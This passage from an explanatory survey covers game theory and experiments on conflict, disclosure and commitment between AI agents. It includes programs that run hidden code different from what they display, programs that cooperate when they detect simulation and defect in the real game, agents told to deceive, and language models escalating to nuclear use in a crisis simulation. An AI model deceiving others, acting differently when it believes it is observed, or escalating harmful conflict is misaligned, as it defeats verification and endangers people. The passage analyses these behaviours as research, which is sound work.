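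The receiver also has a weak point in one of two places, and the proposer can make a sneak attack on either one, whether or not there is a war. The proposer gains 0.1 and the receiver loses 0.3 if the attack hits the weak point, but the proposer loses 0.2 if it misses, so it does not attack when it has to guess. Inspectors who measured the receiver's strength would also find the weak point. A strong receiver could avoid war by admitting them, but it would get an offer of only 0.6 and then lose 0.3 to the attack. Because it expects 0.6 from war, it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

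DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side submit a device that commits it to two things:

- whom it shows its private information to, depending on the other side's device
- what it does, depending on the other side's device and on anything that device has shown it.

Here, the receiver's device could allow full inspection only if the proposer's device rules out a sneak attack and offers 0.65 to a strong receiver and 0.22 to a weak one. Otherwise, the receiver reveals nothing and fights.

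| | Proposer's average | Strong receiver | Weak receiver | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.82 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Inspection if the proposer's device reciprocates | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0 |

Conditional disclosure leaves everyone better off than no inspection. With more than two agents, those that keep to the agreement share their information with each other but not with the one that broke it, because some punishments work only while the punished agent is uncertain.

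DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each agent, whatever it privately knows, at least what it could get under the harshest punishment. These payoffs always include some that are efficient, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse.

Fey and Ramsay's impossibility result, for the case where war reduces each side's payoff by only 0.05, arises because any receiver can claim to be the strongest. Requiring receivers to prove their strength avoids this problem, because an agreement can then give each one a share equal to its chance of winning. Each side gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0.45 from war.

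The result requires strong assumptions. Agents must disclose only true information, and others must be able to check it. Devices must be able to recognise each other, and their owners must be unable to override them. The agents must also start with the same beliefs about what each might privately know, and share a source of random numbers. Even then, the theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, not that the agents will find it. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and power to commit.

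They also showed how to build approximate versions of these devices from programs that simulate each other, like Oesterheld's. If each program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time, a player can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game by deviating. But the programs must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that detected it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

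### Is the code on display the code that runs?

An agent could also show one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle, and their theorem assumes it away.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent displays Tennenholtz's program but secretly runs one that defects. The other side detects the fake with probability *d* and, when it does, defects in response, so the faker gets 1 instead of 4. Faking therefore gets 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from honest cooperation if *d* is above one third, so even a fairly poor check is enough in this game. The check must be more reliable when a lone defector gains more, as is likely in the most important conflicts. If a lone defector got 31 instead of 4, for example, the check would have to catch more than 93 per cent of fakes.

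Showing code can also give away the secrets an agent wanted to trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could keep the code for their strategy separate from the code that holds their private information. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what their devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This protects secrets, but it does not prove that the copy in the box matches the agent outside, or that the agent has no other copies free of the commitment. A trusted third party that ran the agents' servers could vouch for them, but the agents would then depend on it.

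Even genuine code may be hard to understand. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in a vast set of numbers, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between AI systems and people, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure.

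### Conflicts that disclosure cannot prevent

Even perfect disclosure would remove only some causes of war. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) extends Fearon's list of causes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, their list covers every way rational agents can end up in costly conflict. The table adds a remedy for each cause.

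| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | A country hides its strength to protect a weak point | Disclosure, with conditions if necessary |
| Inability to commit to a settlement | A rising power cannot promise to respect today's bargain | Binding commitments |
| A prize that the agents can neither divide nor draw lots for | Two countries claim the same holy site | A lottery whose result binds the loser |
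| A poor equilibrium, although a better one exists | Two hunters each abandon the stag because they expect the other to | Agreement on the better equilibrium |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers go on because each expects the other to back up | Compatible plans |
| Fear that others will punish cooperation | An agent submits a program that always defects, in case a cooperative one attracts punishment | Confidence that nobody will do so |

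Disclosure directly addresses only the causes that come from private information. When Fearon's declining country attacked a rising one, for example, it already understood its rival well enough to know that any bargain would collapse.

Some agents might also have preferences that make agreement harder. If two ordinary countries would each lose 0.1 in a war, the bargaining range is 0.2 wide. If one is spiteful and counts each unit the other loses as half a unit gained, the range shrinks to about 0.13. Disclosure could reveal the spite but would not widen the range. Clifton and colleagues suggest that training might produce such preferences if it rewards AI systems for doing better than their opponents instead of for doing well.

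They also give reasons why even capable AI systems might not use disclosure and commitment. In the early stages of a race, an agent that stopped to redesign itself to be more transparent might fall dangerously far behind. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other. It may also be impossible to summarise how willing a very complex agent is to fight, so others could find out only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

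Perfect commitment and disclosure might end some kinds of conflict, but a small increase in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging agents to make and carry out more threats.

### Commitment races

The last problem becomes more serious if an agent can commit before it knows what others have done. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger for agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. If it learns that another agent has already made a binding demand, it has reason to yield. So each agent would rather make its own demand before learning about anyone else's, which leads to a commitment race.

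One of Kokotajlo's examples was chicken, the truck drivers' game. Suppose AI systems drive the trucks, with the same payoffs as before. Each driver can either commit immediately to going on or wait to see what the other has done. If both wait, they toss a coin for the right of way, and each gets 1.5 on average.

| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and look | 1.5 | 1 |
| Commit at once | 2 | −10 |

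If a driver knows that the other will wait and look, it should commit. If it thinks there is a probability *k* that the other has committed, its expected payoff is 2 − 12*k* from committing and 1.5 − 0.5*k* from waiting, so it should commit if *k* is below 1/23, or about 4 per cent. If both drivers believe *k* is below that threshold, they both commit and crash.

Being known to watch carefully and respond sensibly is therefore dangerous for a driver, as it was for firm 2, because it encourages others to commit first. Schelling's house buyer protected himself by being unable to receive letters, but if both drivers make themselves unreachable, neither learns of the other's commitment in time.

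Kokotajlo added that an agent that can predict another's code may discover its commitment just by thinking, so "before" does not have to mean earlier by the clock. This possibility gives the agent a reason to stop thinking and commit early, even though more thought might lead to a better commitment. He wrote that agents as a group would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing sooner.

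Even agents that only want to protect themselves from bullying could end up at war. Kokotajlo imagined two agents that resolve to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. Suppose agents A and B must share 100 units of computing power, and B can use at most 50. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains, which gives each agent 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A commits to punishing anyone who leaves it less than 67, and B does the same for 50, they cannot both be satisfied.

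Reading each other's code does not solve this problem if the agents have to write their programs first. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants that have to choose a time for their owners to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the owners don't meet and both get nothing.

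Each owner thinks the other has probably submitted a flexible program, which picks its owner's favourite slot unless it meets a program that always picks the other slot. The best response to a flexible program is one that always picks its own owner's favourite. If both owners submit such a program, one program picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and both owners get nothing. This happens even though each program can read the other perfectly, because neither can change its choice.

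Kokotajlo considered the objection that costly fights and submission to threats are fairly rare among people today. He replied that AI systems could make devastating commitments just by altering their code, and might care less about their reputations. But he was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

### Deciding in advance what to act on

Some researchers think agents can escape the race with a better way of making decisions. Before receiving any information, an updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best, and it then follows that plan whatever it learns. Suppose an updateless driver plans to go on even if it sees that the other driver has committed. If the other driver can predict this, it will not commit, because it would get −10 by committing and 1.5 by waiting. An ordinary driver could not make the same plan credible, because it would do better to back up once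 the other truck was coming.

An updateless agent does not have to avoid information, as long as it acts on what it learns only in the ways its plan allows. In effect, it can ignore an observation, as Savage's decision-maker could and firm 2 could not.

Choosing the plan is difficult because letting an action depend on information helps the agent adapt but can also let others manipulate it. Which effect is larger depends on what the others are like, and the agent has to judge this from its initial beliefs. If two updateless drivers each start out confident that the other will back down, both may plan to keep going. They would then crash even if each saw the other coming.

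Another reply is to resist unfair demands only as much as necessary. Clifton and colleagues mention AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's solution for agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose one agent thinks that 5 each is a fair division of 10, but the other demands 6. The first agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other earns slightly less on average than the 5 it would get from a fair split, however early it commits to its demand. The talks fail only about one time in six. This deters unfair demands only if the other side expects it, and an agent that has already committed to punishing all refusals may still punish them.

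Agents could also agree to a delay before any commitment takes effect. Suppose that, within a second of each other, both drivers commit to going on, before either can see what the other has done. With the delay, their commitments become binding only after a minute. During that minute, each driver submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel its commitment, and the one that committed later can make its decision conditional on the other's. The later driver can then cancel if the earlier one does not, which gives them 1 and 2 instead of −10 each. But this works only if agents cannot easily make binding commitments outside the system, and an agent that expects to commit first has little reason to join.

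In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to hurry to commit, because an agent loses its advantage only when it learns what the other agent has committed to. It can therefore think carefully and make its own commitment before simulating the other agent. It can also choose a commitment that limits the damage if their demands clash.

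In the post's example, two agents divide a pie. If both demand 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then another half a per cent for every 1 per cent by which it falls short of its own demand. Each ends up with 47 per cent. The same rule does much more damage when the demands overlap more:

| Each side's demand | What each side gets | Share of the pie destroyed |
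|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The rule keeps a small disagreement from becoming a disaster only if the agents guess each other's demands quite accurately without simulating each other.

A day after publishing the post, its author put the chance that the solution works at only 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough for the other to influence it. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent does better by making an exception and yielding to opponents that committed before they could have known about the exception. But if agents do this, committing early and without thinking can win again. The author still thought the rule might stop small overlaps from escalating.

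### Safe Pareto improvements

Bargainers who cannot agree on what is fair may still be able to reduce the harm from their disagreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, and sometimes leave at least one better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

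DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two sides that would otherwise fight over a territory. They could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The two sides would not have to agree on what either deserves. If the territory is worth 1 to each side, each has an even chance of winning, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, then the lottery is worth 0.5 to each and war is worth 0.4.

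Programs can do something similar by renegotiating. Each contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. When two such programs interact, they work out what their defaults would do. If both rules produce the same improvement on that outcome, the programs adopt it. Otherwise, they play their defaults. The scheduling assistants, whose defaults lead to no meeting, could agree on slot 3 and get 1 each.

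DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about beliefs, players always prefer programs that can renegotiate. One assumption is that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. Players will also accept improvements at least until each gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player. The result does not guarantee anything better, although slot 1 would give one owner 3 without lowering the other's payoff.

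A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement. Designers could make an AI system respond to the threat of a harmless act, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would respond to a threat against what its owner really values. An opponent could then gain as much by threatening the harmless act, and carrying out that threat would do little damage.

But making conflict less harmful can also make it more common. In the truck game, suppose the drivers can renegotiate any collision into both backing up, so that each gets 0 instead of −10. If their choices stayed the same, this would never hurt either driver. But a driver now gains from committing whenever the chance that the other has committed is below one in three, rather than one in 23. In the equilibrium where both drivers commit with the same probability, each driver's average payoff falls from 1.48 to 1.33.

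The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it does not encourage the other side to demand more. How agents would check this is an open question.

According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but may first make commitments that rule them out. In one example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to withdraw its demand if the demands clashed, but may not have done so because the other might exploit the promise. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements.

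### Insurance before anyone knows who is stronger

Agents could also try to reach an agreement before they know which of them will be stronger. Hirshleifer's argument about insurance suggests that accurate forecasts could remove this opportunity. This is an inference from his model, not a finding about AI systems.

Suppose two AI systems will divide 100 units of resources, and each is equally likely to become the stronger one. The stronger system will be able to take 80 units without a fight, leaving 20 for the other. If each system's utility is the square root of what it gets, it values an even chance of 80 or 20 the same as a certain 45. Before either knows which will be stronger, both would therefore gain by promising to take 50 each. After a perfect forecast, the system that expects 80 has no reason to make that promise.

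As with the farmers, a less reliable forecast would do less damage. If it were right three times in four, the systems could still partly insure each other, and before the forecast each would value its prospects as much as a guaranteed 48.8. Suspicion that one system had already seen a forecast could also prevent the deal, as it did for the farmers.

The benefit depends on the systems' attitudes to risk. A system whose utility rises in direct proportion to its resources values an even chance of 80 or 20 the same as a guaranteed 50, so it gains nothing from the insurance itself. It could still gain if the deal prevented a war, such as an attack by a system that expected to fall behind.

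Insurance also requires commitment, because the stronger system will later have an incentive to keep its 80 units. Researchers have discussed similar deals in which each side in an AI race promises to respect the other's values if it wins. The loser has no reason to rely on this promise unless it binds the winner, so the two systems would need to inspect the code that binds them without learning which of them is ahead. DiGiovanni and Clifton's idea of separating an agent's strategy from its private information might allow this, if the code for the promise revealed nothing about the agent's strength.

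## 2017 to 2026: experiments with AI agents that know more about each other

The theory of program equilibrium assumes agents that never misread a rival's code or break a commitment. Experimenters have so far studied less reliable agents, mostly large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The big advantage of these experiments over those with people is that a researcher can give the same model different facts about its opponent and change nothing else, which separates the effect of knowing more from the effect of being more capable.

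Programs have bargained in ordinary language since at least 2017. That year, according to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), Lewis and colleagues showed that programs could learn to negotiate this way, and that planning ahead by trying out ways the conversation might continue could improve the results.

### Bargainers who know what the other side wants

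Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The two agents had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each had its own priorities. The researchers gave neither agent, one agent or both a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition.

In the table, a score of 0 is as good for an agent as walking away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal contract. The last two columns count each failure to agree as 0.

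| Who had the list | No deal | Buyer, if they agreed | Seller, if they agreed | Buyer overall | Seller overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer | 12% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 22% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 14% | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Sellers did worse with the list than without it. The models' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but sellers then moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted and got little in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The sellers' loss probably didn't come from the buyer reacting to a better-informed opponent. They would apparently have done better to ignore the list, as Savage's decision-maker could.

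The failure rates are less reliable. In a second experiment, only 5 per cent of negotiations failed when neither side had the list, so the gap between 13 and 22 per cent could be chance. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take nearly 300 negotiations under each condition. The second experiment also made agents write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. This did not help, as 20 per cent of negotiations in which both sides had the list failed with these plans, compared with 13 per cent without them.

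*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, mostly by having copies of the same model interact. In one game, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price. With coarse information, each knew only that some price would benefit them both. With full information, each knew exactly what the item was worth to the buyer and what it cost the seller.

Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 1 by how evenly it divided the gains. An equal split scores 1, a 70–30 split 0.84 and a 94–6 split about 0.23.

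| Model | Messages allowed | Agreements, coarse information | Agreements, full information | Evenness, coarse | Evenness, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 70% | 93% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.17 |

Full information made these two models agree more often, but on much less equal terms. This resembles the war example, where a proposer who knows the receiver's strength offers just enough to avoid a fight. When the game allowed only one offer and one reply, fully informed GPT-5.1 sellers took 97 per cent of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4 per cent if they responded to it. Longer conversations made the split more even for most models, though not for Grok 4.7.

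Giving exact information to only one side had mixed results. When the seller made the single offer, knowing the buyer's value increased the seller's gain in all ten models, compared with when both sides had coarse information. When the buyer made the offer, the seller was no better off for knowing the buyer's value in nine of the ten. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the seller's knowledge, because the uninformed buyer also lost the assurance that a profitable price existed.

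In another game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. They could get most of the possible gains by knowing only which goods the other preferred. Knowing the exact values helped some models find better exchanges, but also let them work out how to demand more for themselves at a greater loss to the other side. With two kinds of goods, exact values reduced the joint gains of GPT-6 Sol from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum and raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72 to 86 per cent. With ten kinds of goods, where good exchanges are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models.

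Information did the most damage in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each named one price without seeing the others'. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the bid was at least the asking price.

Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 30. If both know these figures, the buyer may bid 40 and the seller may ask for 70. They then fail to trade, although any price between 30 and 80 would benefit both.

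| Model | Share of possible gains, agents know only rankings | Share of possible gains, agents know all values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Full information lowered the total gains of nine of the ten models. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the agents asked for too much. Unlike the two bargainers, they could not revise their prices.

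These experiments separate knowledge from general ability, because each model faces the same markets with more and with less information. But both studies vary only who has the information, not whether an informed agent's opponent knows that the agent is informed. The results may depend on how much the models reason, since Erdogan and colleagues ran the main experiments at a low reasoning setting.

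### When everyone can see more

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much every agent in a group learned about the others in six games. More information tended to raise the group's welfare in three games where the agents' usual behaviour already served the group, such as coordination games. It tended to lower welfare in the other three, where it spread free-riding or led too many agents to the same place. In every game, welfare rose and fell as information increased, so giving agents the most information did not always produce the highest or lowest welfare.

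Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied a game closer to war, in which twenty copies of GPT-5 mini built up industry and armed forces and could attack their neighbours. An attacker with 8 military units would defeat a neighbour with 5, keep 3 units and seize up to 3 units of industry. An attack on a stronger neighbour gained nothing. All the agents depended on a shared natural environment, which their industry and armies used up.

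In half the runs, every agent could see its neighbours' resources and forces. This almost tripled the number of attacks, as one would expect when greedy attackers can see which neighbours are weak. Yet the average survival rate stayed at 55 per cent, and about twice as many runs ended with several agents still alive. The share of the environment that remained rose from 3.5 to 22.6 per cent.

The rise in attacks is hard to interpret, because agents that could see their neighbours also played longer and so had more chances to attack. The researchers ran each combination of settings only once and ran the two information conditions on separate machines. The knowledge was mutual, so the experiment cannot show what one agent would gain by seeing its neighbours in secret.

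Knowing more of an opponent's past can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents played the prisoner's dilemma with access to different amounts of past play. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87 per cent of the time with no history, 99 per cent with one round and 25 per cent with 80 rounds. Three other models, from the Gemma and Llama families, cooperated almost every time regardless of how much history they had. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation could come partly from the longer instructions rather than from what the history revealed.

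### Agents that know how their opponent thinks

Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, which could give them a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice as you with probability *b* and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from the disk-space example, you get 3*b* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation looks better if *b* is above one third. This reasoning is controversial because your choice does not cause the other agent's choice.

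In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0, reached full cooperation at a score somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose largely at random. Each model gave only ten answers at each score, but the difference between never and always cooperating is too large to be chance.

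The models did not need accurate information to cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random similarity scores. When models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged their similarity themselves, they consistently rated themselves as very similar and cooperated more reliably than with scores from a fixed formula. More accurate information about each other might therefore make some of these agents cooperate less, if it showed that they were less alike than they thought.

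Agents can also read the code that controls their opponent's moves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether language models could understand such code. They showed the models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

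If this accuracy carried over to catching fake programs, it would deter cheating in the disk-space example, but not when a lone defector has much more to gain. Programs written to mislead may be harder to judge than the ordinary ones in this test.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code, and between matches each agent could inspect its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit others and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. In every pairing, both agents could read each other's code and knew this, so the comparison shows the effect of the agents' goals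 rather than of transparency.

In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) ran a contest that tested agents that began with almost no knowledge of their partners. The agents had to haggle, agree on a pub, organise collective action by workers and handle other situations in which cooperation could benefit everyone. In some tests most of the group were copies of the contestant's agent, while in others the agent joined a group of strangers.

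Entrants supplied only the code around the language model, such as an agent's memory and planning steps, so they could not win by using a more powerful model. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Smith and colleagues measured how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners, but did not test whether telling agents more about those partners would help.

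### Predicting an opponent in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose an action. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On the escalation scale, using tactical nuclear weapons scored 450 and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

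The forecast errors in the table come from games without a deadline. The win column covers all games except those between copies of the same model, and the remaining columns cover all games.

| Model | Average forecast error | Games won | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 67% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 50% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 33% | 79% |

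The best forecaster won most often and also used nuclear weapons most often. This is weak evidence that better prediction causes escalation, because there were just three models and they differed in many other ways. Payne also did not vary what the models knew about each other.

Deadlines seem to have mattered more. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and some failed to predict the change. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

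Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne also argues that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, they used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini did not find each other highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear stage on turn 1. Each of these results comes from a single game, and they show no clear pattern.

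### A test of secret and known information

To test whether an agent can do worse because its opponent knows it is informed, an experimenter has to change what the opponent believes without changing what the agent knows. A few words of instruction can do this. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception, one agent learns which room is a "death room". In the basic version, its instructions say that the others do not know it has this information. In another version, the others learn that one agent knows which room it is, but not which agent.

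The card game would allow a more exact test, because theory predicts what each player should earn. The same language model could play both Clara and David under three conditions:

| What the instructions say | David's best reply | Clara's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player learns the card's colour | Contradict Clara | 25 | 25 |
| Clara learns it, and David's instructions do not mention this | Contradict Clara | 50 | 0 |
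| Clara learns it, and both players know that she has | Repeat Clara's colour | 1 | 1 |

Clara should gain 25 from her own knowledge between the first and second conditions, then lose 49 between the second and third because David finds out. Together these changes make up the loss of 24 from known information.

Since the model stays the same, a difference in general ability cannot explain a difference between conditions. The experimenter could repeat the test with stronger and weaker models to see whether ability changes the size of the effect. To study separately what happens when David can predict Clara better, the experimenter could also give half of the Davids an accurate description of how Clara chooses when she has seen the card and when she has not.

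A model might switch to repeating Clara's colour just because the instructions mention that she may be informed. To check this, the experimenter could tell David the chance that she has seen the card. He should still contradict her if that chance is 90 per cent, and repeat her colour if it is 99 per cent. Some runs should include an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since Kundu and colleagues found that even meaningless scores can change what models do. New names and payoffs would make it harder for a model to recall the answer from its training.

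The war example would test whether the same difference in knowledge causes fights. If war costs each side 0.1, the proposer makes the same offer whether or not it knows that the receiver is informed, so secret and known information should lead to the same amount of war. Other costs separate them, as the predicted war rates show:

| Cost of war to each side | Neither side informed | Receiver informed in secret | Receiver known to be informed | Both informed |
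|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0 |

If the receiver is informed in secret, the proposer always offers what an average receiver would get from war, and the stronger half of receivers refuse. If the proposer knows that the receiver is informed, it adjusts its offer to the cost of war. About 60 games per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a war rate of 50 per cent from one of 25 per cent.

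Real models will probably not match these figures exactly. In two of the conditions with no predicted war, the proposer offers exactly the receiver's expected payoff from war, so a receiver that gives any weight to fairness might refuse. People in Copenhagen often turned down unequal divisions even when refusing cost them money. The experimenter could measure this by having some proposers offer slightly more than the receiver's expected payoff from war and counting how many receivers still fight.
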